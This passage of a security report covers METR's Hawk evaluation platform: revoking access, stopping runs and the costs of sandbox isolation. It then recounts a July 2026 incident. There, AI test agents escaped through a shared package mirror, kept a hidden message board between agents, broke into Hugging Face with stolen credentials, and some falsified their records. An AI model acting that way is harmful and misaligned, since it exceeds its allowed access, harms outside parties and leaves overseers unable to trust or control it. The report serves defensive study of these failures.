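Separate tokens solve this problem and also keep runs from sabotaging each other. Anyone who holds a GitHub token can revoke it, so a run could disrupt others that use the same one. Hawk accepts this risk for public repositories, where the broker gives many runs a single token that can't read private code. If a run revokes that token, other runs' public downloads can fail for up to five minutes, until the broker detects the revocation.

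Model keys are also easier to manage behind a proxy. METR's stolen key in March 2026 belonged to an account that many staff used, so replacing it affected legitimate users too. With Middleman, an administrator can refuse one caller's token without changing the provider's key. Similarly, if the egress proxy adds a GitLab password to requests and the password hasn't leaked, the operator can end one run's proxy without changing the password for others.

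### Cutting off AWS access

An AWS role is a set of permissions that people and programs can take on temporarily. By default, the credentials for a role last one hour, and an administrator can raise this to 12 hours, according to AWS. (Other kinds of temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours.)

AWS evaluates permissions each time someone uses a credential, so an administrator can disable a stolen one by changing the role's permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a control that adds a policy called AWSRevokeOlderSessions, which denies all requests made with credentials issued before a cut-off time. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, the cut-off is about 30 seconds in the future to give the policy time to spread.

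The policy doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role after the cut-off, so an administrator should disable the thief's way of signing in before revoking the sessions. Otherwise, the thief can sign in again and get credentials that the policy allows.

The policy affects every user of the role, including colleagues and servers, and they all then need new credentials. An administrator can avoid this by writing a policy that denies only particular sessions. Roles created through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for staff logins, need a different procedure because administrators can't edit them directly.

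A policy based on issue time also has no effect on long-term access keys because, according to AWS, requests signed with them don't carry an issue time. If the thief found or created such a key, someone has to deactivate it separately.

### Cutting off shells and VPN connections

An open Session Manager shell can keep working after all of this. The engineer's permissions determine whether a session may start, but its commands run under a local account on the machine and can use the machine's own role. Denying the engineer's role does not remove the permissions of the machine's role.

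AWS's *End a session* describes a terminate command that permanently closes a user's connection to the machine. Session Manager also closes a session after 20 minutes without activity, but this is weak protection against someone who wants to stay connected. Even resizing the window counts as activity, according to AWS's *Specify an idle session timeout value*. Reconnecting after a network fault also resets the timer.

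Sessions have no maximum length by default. AWS's *Specify maximum session duration* lets an administrator set one of between one minute and 24 hours.

An administrator should assume that removing the engineer's permission to start sessions leaves an open shell running, because it isn't one of these ways to end a session. It is safest to remove the permission first and then terminate the shell, so that the engineer can't open another. Staff also have to look for anything the engineer left behind. A background program may keep running after the shell closes, and an added SSH key, like the one METR's attacker installed in March, may let the engineer back in.

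On a Tailscale network, an administrator can remove the stolen laptop from the list of devices. The coordination server then sends the other machines an update that removes the laptop's public key. Once a machine receives the update, WireGuard discards the laptop's packets, including those from connections that were already open. A machine that can't reach the coordination server may keep the key until it reconnects.

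Tightening an access rule may not end a connection in progress, because firewalls often check a rule only when a connection starts. Disabling the engineer's account at the identity provider is also not enough by itself, because the laptop's own key may keep working until Tailscale next requires a sign-in or an administrator removes the device.

### A stolen laptop, hour by hour

Suppose a thief takes an engineer's unlocked laptop at noon. The engineer is signed in to Hawk, holds AWS credentials for a role with a 12-hour limit, and has an open Session Manager shell. Staff learn of the theft at 2 pm and disable the engineer's account, and the change takes one minute to spread.

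This example assumes Hawk's login tokens last an hour. The thief has also used the engineer's login to start evaluations with code that copies the evaluations' job tokens off the runners. This is possible because runners have open internet access.

The table shows the latest time at which each kind of access ends. In the last two columns, staff also delete the thief's runs, deny the older AWS sessions and terminate the shell by 2:01 pm. They delete any later runs as soon as the thief starts them. In the last column, Hawk's load balancer is private and staff have also removed the laptop from the VPN.

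| What the thief holds | Staff only disable the account | Staff also revoke access; Hawk is public | Staff also revoke access; Hawk is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk login token | 3:01 pm | 3:01 pm | 2:01 pm |
| Download links | 4:01 pm | 4:01 pm | 3:01 pm |
| Copied job tokens | No fixed end | 4:01 pm | 2:01 pm |
| GitHub tokens for private repositories | No fixed end | 5:01 pm | 3:01 pm |
| AWS role credentials | 2:01 am | 2:01 pm | 2:01 pm |
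| Open shell | No fixed end | 2:01 pm | 2:01 pm |

If staff only disable the account, the thief's runs can continue, and Kubernetes keeps giving them new job tokens. The shell also stays open as long as the thief keeps using it.

The 5:01 pm figure comes from three one-hour tokens used in a row. The thief's last login token works until 3:01 pm, and the thief can use it to start one more run just before it expires. Staff delete that run immediately, but the copied job token still works until 4:01 pm. Just before then, the thief exchanges it for a GitHub token that lasts until 5:01 pm.

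A private load balancer cuts the worst case from about three hours to one hour, because the thief can no longer reach Hawk's API or the token broker. Download links, some of which last an hour, still work because they go directly to S3. GitHub tokens also still work, because GitHub is on the public internet. The five-minute provisioning tokens aren't in the table because the laptop never holds one.

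The longest-lasting access is fairly narrow, since each GitHub token can read only one repository. The two hours before anyone noticed the theft are probably more serious, because the thief could use everything the engineer could, and revocation doesn't recover files already copied.

### Routine departures and emergencies

METR's audited procedures give staff three days to remove a departing employee's access to the platform's systems. METR uses a checklist for this and reviews everyone's access each quarter, which gives it another chance to find forgotten accounts. Three days may be reasonable when someone leaves on good terms, but would be far too long after a theft.

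Automatic removal is faster but can fail without anyone noticing. If an operator connects Okta to Hawk, deactivating a person in Okta also removes their login for Hawk's results database. Okta doesn't retry failed updates automatically, so if the connecting program is down, the database login remains until someone repeats the update. Hawk has an alarm that goes off when that program has been down for five minutes. PostgreSQL, the database software, checks the right to log in only when a connection opens, so staff also need to close any connection the person still has.

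People who change projects keep some access. Hawk lets them read the records of their own past model calls even after they lose permission to use the model, because they had already received the contents. They may also be able to read the stored text if the operator has enabled access to it. Code they downloaded through Hawk stays on their machines, and METR advises operators to grant downloads only to people who are allowed to keep the code.

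METR moved much faster in March 2026. It immediately revoked all access for the researcher whose server had been attacked, stopped the server and replaced every credential on it. It also copied the disk of the researcher's laptop before wiping it, and notified the AI company whose models the attacker had used.

METR's response in May was broader because it knew that attackers were targeting it but didn't know what they might have reached. It turned off nearly all its public services and cut off staff access to sensitive data while it investigated. This presumably stopped a lot of work, but METR could do it without first identifying a compromised account.

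Restoring a service after a shutdown can also restore its vulnerabilities. METR's shutdown included the public database query tool that contained a bug, and METR restored the tool a few days later, before it had found the bug. The attackers didn't try the tool again. METR has since shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and added spending alerts to keys where possible.

### Stopping the model

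An engineer who is worried about a run can often use Hawk's relay to cancel just one command or sample. If the run requires approval for commands, METR also lets a reviewer reject a command, or end the sample and have Hawk score the work so far. After a rejection, the agent may try something else.

The engineer can end the whole run with `hawk stop` or `hawk delete`. `hawk stop` interrupts the agents, scores their partial work and saves the results. `hawk delete` kills the run immediately and removes its containers. METR keeps any logs and checkpoints already saved to S3.

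Stopping a run can be slow. If Hawk has split the run across several runners, the parts that haven't started yet still create and remove a sandbox for every sample before they finish. An agent's background programs may also have time to act while the scorer works. If an agent is attacking a real system, the engineer should delete the run, even if that loses the scores.

Deleting the sandbox can destroy evidence, because it removes the sandbox's files and running programs, along with anything the runner hadn't yet saved. An investigator could still read the commands in the saved transcript but could no longer examine a program the agent had written and left running.

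A cluster administrator may be able to avoid this trade-off by blocking the sandbox's network traffic first. Staff could then stop the agent and copy the files over the management channel, which would usually stay open. This takes time and practice, and it wouldn't block web tools that the model's provider runs.

Evaluators can set `cleanup: false` in the run file to keep the runner and sandboxes for investigation after the work finishes. If the run uses restricted credentials, Hawk then stops renewing its working credentials but sets no deadline for removing the containers. `hawk stop` may not remove them once the run is idle, so someone has to delete the run after examining it.

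By default, a human baseline's sandbox stays up after the evaluation ends. Hawk removes the test-taker's SSH key from the jump host at that point, but SSH checks a key only at login, so an open session may continue. Deleting the run closes the session because it removes the sandbox.

METR lets engineers set a spending cap in dollars. When a run reaches the cap, Hawk cancels unfinished work without scoring it, even if nobody is watching. Model calls already in progress can still push spending past the cap, and Hawk doesn't count calls made directly from a sandbox. The cap might have limited a theft like the one in March if the intruder had worked through a capped Hawk run, but it wouldn't have affected a key used elsewhere.

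Someone can still restart a run after it has been stopped or deleted. METR designed deletion to keep the saved logs and checkpoints so that an engineer can resume the work. After an incident, staff should also remove access from anyone who shouldn't be able to resume the run.

`hawk purge` is meant for erasing data and is a poor choice in an emergency. It permanently removes a run's saved files and database entries but not Middleman's log of the model calls, so some prompts and replies may survive. An operator who has enabled purging can turn it off to protect evidence. This also blocks accepted requests that haven't started deleting. The change takes about ten seconds to reach Hawk's API, and a purge that has already passed its check will continue.

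### Emergency access for administrators

Staff may need to stop a run when the person who launched it is asleep or under suspicion. METR's *Web viewer* describes a stop button that only the run's owner can use and that can escalate to a forced stop. Hawk administrators can stop or delete other people's runs, but a new installation has none until an operator sets up the role. Until then, staff would need someone with direct control of the cluster to stop another person's run.

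When an administrator overrides another person's ownership, Hawk records a warning that includes the action and both people. Administrators still can't read results from models they have no permission to use. This makes it easier to give the administrator role to an on-call engineer who should be able to stop a run but has no reason to see a company's unreleased model.

Running evaluations from an administrator's account creates a risk. With user credentials, the runner holds the administrator's login token, so malicious task code could delete other people's runs or change their scores. METR recommends that administrators use a separate account for administrative work or join the administrators' group only for a short time.

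Some of Hawk's most sensitive stores allow access only to the service that needs them and a few named emergency ("break-glass") accounts. For example, an operator can name the accounts that may read the GitHub App's private key, which can be used to create tokens for every repository the App covers. When staff routinely replace that key, they add a new one, wait five minutes for the broker to load it and then delete the old one. After a leak, they might delete the old key first and accept a few minutes of failed downloads.

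Emergency accounts need testing before an incident. A responder may need AWS permission to edit a role, access to the cluster and authority to remove devices from the VPN. If all of these depend on the organisation's usual single sign-on, an outage could lock responders out, and an intruder who controlled the sign-on system could use the emergency accounts too. A separate login protected by a hardware key avoids this dependence, but it is another powerful credential that staff have to store safely and check periodically.

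## What strict isolation costs in protocols, speed and realism

Strict isolation can break the task being run. A program may need a protocol that the sandbox doesn't support, or a GPU that a hardened runtime can't use. Someone then has to decide whether to make an exception.

Each protocol a task needs plausibly widens what the platform has to trust, because either new software has to carry the traffic or an existing filter has to pass traffic it can't read. Hawk is a good test of this, because METR documents what strict isolation breaks and what each exception gives up. METR says most tasks run unchanged at the strict level, so the cases below are a minority.

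### The SSH port for human test-takers

A human test-taker has to log in, so Hawk opens port 2222 on the sandbox's main container to connections from the jump host. It does this even if the task's author has cut that container off from the network. Other containers without network access stay closed, so hidden tests can remain out of reach. Hawk never opens the port for a model's run.

Human baselines can't run at the strict level because it closes the SSH port, but an evaluator can specify a hardened runtime at the standard level. This puts a kernel boundary around the test-taker but leaves the network settings to the task. On Kata, Hawk has to use the "peer" network, because the tighter "lockdown" network gives the virtual machine no network card, which SSH needs.

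Other platforms have the same difficulty. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* explains that people can't forward a port directly to a Kata sandbox, so they install a router that receives the traffic for every sandbox and directs each request by its label. This restores access, but the operator now has to trust the router to keep the sandboxes' traffic apart.

SSH forwards connections in both directions, so a test-taker can connect the sandbox to their own laptop. METR tolerates this for people it trusts with shell access, but gives it as the reason for keeping the SSH port closed to models.

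There are good reasons to treat human test-takers and models differently. An organisation can check who a person is, agree rules with them and hold them responsible afterwards, but it can't do the same with a model. Some evaluations exist to find out whether a model will break such rules. A person also works in one sandbox at a time, whereas a platform may run the same model in hundreds.

Test-takers have internet access on their laptops, and AISI expects some of them to use an ordinary web browser outside the sandbox during a task. Blocking the bridge would keep the sandbox's programs offline, but a test-taker could still look something up and type it into the sandbox.

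A model also doesn't need port 2222, because the runner already delivers the model's commands over the management channel. Opening the port would add a way into the sandbox without making any new task possible.

Choosing the person carefully doesn't protect against malicious software on their laptop, which could use the same SSH session. The bridge can also distort the human baseline, because a test-taker who searches the web or pastes the problem into a chatbot is taking an easier test than a model with no internet access. The evaluator should give both the same access or report the difference alongside the scores.

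### Programs that can't use the proxy

Strict sandboxes reach named hosts through an egress proxy that handles only HTTP/1.1, an older and simpler version of the web's protocol, on ports 80 and 443. The proxy can't carry WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open for uses such as live chat. It also can't carry HTTP/2, which sends many requests over one connection, or gRPC, which programs use to call functions on other machines.

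Some programs fail even though they use ordinary web requests. Java clients and `ssh` ignore the usual proxy settings, so they can't reach any named host. Programs that accept only one particular certificate from a site reject the proxy's. The small version of `wget` in Alpine, a common base for containers, can't fetch encrypted pages through the proxy.

Many of these failures can be fixed without making an exception to the isolation rules. METR recommends using `curl` instead of Alpine's `wget`. If a task involves a chat program that uses WebSockets, the task's author could put a copy of the chat server in a second container. The task can then use WebSockets because requests to the sandbox's own services skip the proxy, and the messages never leave the sandbox.

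If the program has to reach a real outside service, the engineer can choose between several exceptions:

- Running the task at the standard level, with the host in the task's own allowlist, avoids the proxy and should let WebSockets and gRPC through. Hawk still limits the hosts, but it no longer restricts uploads or logs requests.
- Kata's restricted networks send all web traffic through their own proxy, including traffic from programs that ignore proxy settings. However, they permit uploads to most named hosts and slow some work down considerably.
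- A strict Nitro sandbox can have access to a specific address on a specific port, such as a database on port 5432. The proxy carries the connection without reading it. It therefore can't add a password on the sandbox's behalf, and the sandbox has to hold any password the database requires.
- A strict Nitro sandbox can also reach the whole internet through the proxy, if the operator has turned on the necessary setting. The proxy then carries any TCP connection (the kind that web pages, SSH and most databases use) and logs its host, port and size. It can't limit the hosts or see what the agent sends over an encrypted connection.

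The Nitro internet route is good evidence for the rule about trust. The virtual machine has no network card, so Hawk needs other software to carry the machine's traffic through the node. According to METR, this includes a program that runs as root on the node and starts a helper process for each sandbox. Hawk also has to relax one of Kubernetes' standard security checks for these runs and rely on its own check instead. If the kernel kills a helper for making a forbidden system call, METR tells operators to assume that the sandbox has run code on its node.

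### UDP and port scans

Hawk's proxy doesn't carry UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. Name look-ups, many online games and some VPNs use it. For a task that needs UDP, METR recommends the standard level with Kata's "open" network, which has an ordinary network card. The task's own rules still limit which addresses the sandbox can reach. The node logs each connection but doesn't block any, and no proxy checks the contents.

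Port scans are harder to handle because they can appear to work while giving false results. A port scan tries many ports on a machine to find which ones have a program listening, and it is often the first step in attacking a practice network. On the Nitro internet route, the proxy accepts each connection before it reaches the destination, so a scan reports every port as open. Connections between the sandbox's own containers have a similar problem when they take this route, and pings between the containers fail.

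An agent might waste hours on services that don't exist, and its low score would look like a lack of skill. METR advises that tasks that involve scanning neighbouring machines be run separately, in a sandbox that keeps its network card. Evaluators can check for this problem by scanning a known practice target from inside the sandbox before the first real run.

### Browsers and 32-bit programs

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, has its own sandbox to contain malicious web pages. That sandbox needs a kernel feature called user namespaces, which Nitro sandboxes don't provide, so Chromium fails to start in them with its default settings.

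A task can start Chromium with its sandbox switched off, or run under gVisor, where the sandbox works. With the sandbox off, a malicious page that exploits the browser could take over the rest of the agent's environment, although the microVM would still separate it from the node. Under gVisor, the browser keeps its sandbox, but the outer boundary is a substitute kernel instead of a virtual machine. For an agent that browses untrusted pages with nothing valuable in its environment, keeping the microVM seems the better choice.

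A browser keeps its own list of trusted certificates and rejects the one from Hawk's proxy, so it can't open encrypted pages on named hosts. A browsing task may therefore need two exceptions.

Hacking exercises often include 32-bit programs, which need a different version of the Nitro runtime. That version has a weaker filter on the virtual machine's vsock link to its node, so supporting these programs increases what the platform has to trust, even though the task needs no network protocol.

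### GPUs

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computation in machine learning, but none of Hawk's hardened runtimes can pass one through to a sandbox. By default, Hawk rejects any strict task that requests a GPU. An engineer can override this with the `allow_gpu` setting, except on Kata or when the run file specifies a Nitro runtime.

The container with the GPU then runs directly on the node's kernel. It keeps the other strict controls, including the network rules, and the sandbox's other containers keep their hardened runtime. But if the agent has root, it has six administrator powers, such as changing who owns a file, that now act on the node's kernel.

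METR advises compensating for this if the task also runs untrusted code. An engineer can cut off internet access, monitor the run more closely, require human approval for commands, or put the task on its own machines. Separate machines seem the best protection against an escape, because an agent that took over its machine would find no other runs there. The other measures make an escape less likely or less useful to the agent.

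A task's author can keep the agent away from the GPU if the agent only needs answers from a language model. The model can run in a GPU container while the agent works in a hardened one and sends it requests. This doesn't help if the agent has to write GPU code itself, as many research tasks require. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 long engineering tasks, including seven that come with a powerful GPU and would need the exception on Hawk.

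### The cost in speed

METR has measured how much Kata's restricted networks slow programs down. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another started about 35 a second on the lockdown network, compared with about 410 a second on the open network.

The restricted networks record every program start, and each program has to wait until its record is complete. At 35 starts a second, each start takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 on the open network. A build script that starts 10,000 small programs in sequence would take almost five minutes instead of 24 seconds.

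The gap shrinks when programs start in parallel, because one can use the processor while others wait. Eight parallel loops started about 190 programs a second on lockdown and 360 on the open network. With 64 loops, the two networks were equally fast. The delay would hardly affect an agent that runs one long calculation, but an agent that compiles software file by file could lose a large part of its time limit. Task authors can recover much of the speed by running builds in parallel.

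The recording also limits how much data a sandbox can move. Kata's protective software records every byte that enters or leaves the virtual machine and shuts the machine down after about 8 GiB. Command output and files that the runner copies in or out count towards the limit. A task that downloads a large dataset could therefore fail, so METR recommends building large files into the sandbox's image.

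Extra steps also slow staff down, and they may respond by avoiding the sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those users ran the agents in a sandbox. The obstacles they described included setting up the environment and sharing files with it. The survey was an informal one of the author's contacts and fellow students and covered people's own computers, so it is weak evidence about evaluation organisations. METR tries to limit the problem by making work with less sensitive data as easy as possible.

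### Resource limits and scores

Stronger isolation often changes the computer that the agent works on, which can change the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings with the same model and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with each task's recommended resources as a hard limit.

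Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had been crashing would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. In one statistics task, some models started by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

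Six points is a large difference, but agents' scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores from single runs of another coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Repeating the runs averages out that variation but doesn't correct for a memory limit that affects every run.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the platform stops it. Hawk's Nitro sandboxes can't do this because each virtual machine has a fixed size and can't briefly exceed it, so a task's author has to choose a size with some room to spare. If the author specifies nothing, a container usually gets half a processor and 2 GiB of memory. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

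Removing the network card from a strict Nitro sandbox can also shrink its virtual machine by up to one processor and 128 MiB of memory. METR warns that results from before and after this change aren't directly comparable. An evaluator who makes a network exception halfway through a comparison should therefore rerun the earlier models.

Benchmark rankings may be more reliable than scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents stayed almost the same. The stable order is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but much less so for someone deciding whether a model has passed a fixed danger threshold. They also found that changes to outside software after a benchmark's release can alter its tasks. A sandbox with its own copies of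 that software avoids this problem.

### Missing files and artificial surroundings

A strict network can make a task impossible, for example if the run file omits a host that the task needs. The agent may then keep looking for another way to get the missing files. OpenAI's agents were working on impossible tasks before the July 2026 incident. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) gave models similar tasks with missing files or no internet, and the models often inferred that they were being tested.

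If a task loses access to a host it needs, evaluators should treat the result as a broken test instead of a wrong answer. *RecreationWorld* (2026) takes a similar approach in an evaluation where agents rebuild programs that they can use but whose code they can't see. If an isolation check fails, the run doesn't count, and the model's score isn't reduced.

An agent in an unusually bare sandbox can also infer that it is being tested. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested whether coding agents would run untrusted code, using a virtual machine with few software libraries and no network card. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions may have affected how the agents worked and let them recognize the test. A Nitro sandbox without a network card is also unusual because AWS doesn't synchronize its clock.

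Adding access doesn't necessarily make the sandbox more convincing. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent can use file access to find parts of the test software and network access to check what it has been told against the outside world. AISI's OpenClaw experiment also found that an agent could learn a lot from inside a closed network.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters most if it changes the agent's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Tests in artificial surroundings might therefore make a model look safer than it is. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may have been both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest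 to refuse.

A model may recognise a test by its task or by its surroundings, and it helps to know which. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by putting ordinary coding tasks from AISI's own work into a simulated environment. Models then had to tell the simulated session from a real one. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models found the simulated session easier to recognise when its task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

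Another language model wrote the simulated environment's responses, so the realism didn't depend on a live network connection. Believable files and replies may therefore matter more for realism than internet access, which can't make a strange task look ordinary. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting a simulation.

### Running internet tests separately

One response to these difficulties is to keep most tests offline and run the few that need the live internet separately. The case for this is strong, because internet access can make a test less valid as well as less safe. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how an agent searching the web may find pages about the benchmark, sometimes with the answers. If the agent copies an answer, its score doesn't measure its reasoning. The agents in *RecreationWorld* could similarly have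 downloaded the original program instead of rebuilding it.

Some abilities need current information. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents with questions about recent and obscure facts, because agents can often answer older questions from memory and use search only to confirm their guess. Without search, models answered fewer than 2% of the new questions correctly. An offline test with old questions would mostly have measured what the models remembered.

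A saved copy of the web is a useful middle way between live access and none. In OWE-Bench, agents can search and read a copy from 1 October 2026, but have no other network access and can't download software or data. Every model gets the same pages, whenever it is tested. An agent can't create an account on a saved page or send anything to its owner, which rules out most of what went wrong in AISI's July tests. Cole and colleagues note that the copy doesn't control for what a model already knows or for how the search tool ranks pages. It is also unsuitable for tasks that involve using a live service.

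Separating the tests can hide risks that appear only when abilities combine. An agent might be harmless when it attacks a practice network offline or when it searches the web, but dangerous when it can fetch new tools during an attack. To measure that combination, evaluators have to allow it in at least one run. A practice network with its own package server and fake websites can reproduce much of it without exposing real systems.

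Running internet tests separately is therefore a sensible default. It reduces the number of agents with internet access, so staff can watch them more closely, but it doesn't make those tests safe. Hawk can give one task in a run internet access while the others stay offline, but some exceptions, including the Nitro internet route, need their own run.

### Deciding what to grant

AISI designed its sandboxing guidance to support case-by-case decisions between the technical leads and the senior people responsible for an evaluation. Involving both seems wise, because a task's author has an obvious interest in making the task work. Before granting a protocol, they could ask these questions in order:

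1. Does the test measure something that needs a live connection? If the agent only needs certain files or packages, the author can build them into the sandbox.
2. Can another program, a second container or a saved copy of the web do the same job? If so, the task may need no exception.
3. What is the smallest grant that works? Read-only access to a named host is safer than unrestricted traffic to that host, and a single address and port is safer than the whole internet.
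4. What will the logs still contain? If the grant bypasses the proxy, the operator may need to set up network logs before the run.
5. Does the exception change the sandbox's processor, memory or runtime? If it does, the evaluator should rerun any models whose scores are part of the comparison.

The answers determine which safeguards the run needs:

| Grant | What it gives up | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
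| SSH for a human test-taker | Effective network rules | A trusted person and laptop, a hardened runtime, hidden tests in a container with no network |
| A named host without the proxy | Limits on uploads and a log of requests | A hardened runtime, network logs, no secrets in the sandbox |
| One address and port | The proxy's ability to read the traffic or add a password | A check on what else the address leads to, an account with few permissions |
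| UDP on Kata's open network | The proxy's checks | A short list of permitted addresses, a review of the node's connection log |
| The whole internet | Any limit on which public hosts the agent can contact | Human approval of commands, live monitoring, someone ready to delete the run |
| A GPU | The kernel boundary | Machines that no other run uses, or no internet and closer monitoring |
| A browser without its own sandbox | Protection from malicious pages inside the agent's environment | A microVM, no credentials in the sandbox |

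METR recommends launching one small run before a large one, because most refusals appear only when a run starts. The engineer should also use the small run to check that the new protocol works from inside the sandbox and that a host outside the grant is still unreachable. An exception should cover only the task that needs it, and the engineer should remove it from the run file before reusing the file for another test.

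## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of these controls

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server, which is an ordinary exception. Agents used that server to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Most of the detail comes from two accounts that appeared on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting its failures favourably. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. They did not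 assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or remedies, so the evidence on those comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The intended design

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software vulnerability, which the agent must turn into a working attack and use to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

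Each run had its own container, and separate controls limited the container's network traffic. Agents got packages from an internal mirror, a server that fetches public packages and keeps copies. The mirror used JFrog's Artifactory software, which OpenAI hosted itself. Some other research workloads could also fetch web content through a central cache.

The advantages of this design are that the containers don't have to contact public package servers and the operator can control outside traffic in one place. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

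OpenAI intended the runs to be isolated from one another, but it gave them a common server, the mirror, on which they could store files. The sandboxes could reach the mirror, the mirror could reach the internet, and many runs logged in to the mirror with the same credential.

### A way out and a message board

The mirror made requests on behalf of the containers, and agents found flaws that let them choose where some of those requests went. This gave the containers an indirect path to the internet, because they were allowed to contact the mirror and the mirror was allowed to contact the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then reached it through the mirror.

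The sandbox's exposure therefore included everything the mirror could contact, apart from anything blocked by a control other than the mirror's own software.

Agents also used the mirror to communicate with each other. In May they used the shared credential to leave notes there for other agents, without needing a software flaw. After OpenAI removed that credential in July, agents found another place on the mirror to leave messages. According to METR, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

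Giving each run its own password would have made the notes easier to trace, but it would not have isolated the runs. Isolating them would have required a separate mirror for each run, or a fixed set of packages on a server where agents could not write anything or see each other's requests.

Sharing a server also increases the harm from a single discovery. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose there were 20,000, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out alone. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. On average, two would get out if the runs were isolated, but with a message board those two could tell all the others how to do it.

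### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI's earliest known case of an agent leaving a file on the mirror dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through the mirror and failed. On 12 May an agent with a similar problem left a note asking others to upload a missing file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board.

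Agents first used the mirror to reach outside addresses on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. But almost six weeks later, the leaders handling a security incident on the mirror still did not know about the message board.

Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload created a repository on Hugging Face through the web cache, using login tokens that users had accidentally made public. The cache was another shared service that let agents do more than its purpose required. A proxy that accepts only read requests would have made this much harder.

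On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the mirror through a previously unknown flaw. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff understood what was happening but advised that the run did not need to stop, so better detection would not have helped at that point.

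Agents kept using the mirror heavily, and it became unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July staff found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt mirror came online early on 6 July, without the shared credential and with the known vulnerable functions blocked. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

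The repair closed the known routes. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed on 6 July. But sandboxes could still contact a complicated server that had internet access, and OpenAI was relying on it to have no other serious flaws.

Leaving the problem open for weeks may also have changed the research model in ways that repairing the mirror could not undo. OpenAI trained the model while the message board and the internet route were available. It later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply in one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

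### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. By that evening they had a new message board. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

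On 11 July, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain production secrets and then run commands. They first ran code on one worker, a program that processes datasets, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 workers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

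Agents collected temporary cloud credentials from some of Hugging Face's workers through the instance metadata service, which Hawk blocks for every sandbox. They also found a key for Hugging Face's VPN and used it to add a compromised machine they controlled at Modal to the network. This gave them access to code repositories that Hugging Face's network rules would otherwise have protected. A VPN that requires someone to approve each new device might have stopped this, depending on what the stolen key was authorised to do.

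METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 that took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents falsified parts of their own records.

The broken tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board. Agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scorer to reject strings obtained that way. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got the string, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

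Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off access. OpenAI had not yet detected it.

### Discovery and containment

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model was responsible, as Willison points out. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

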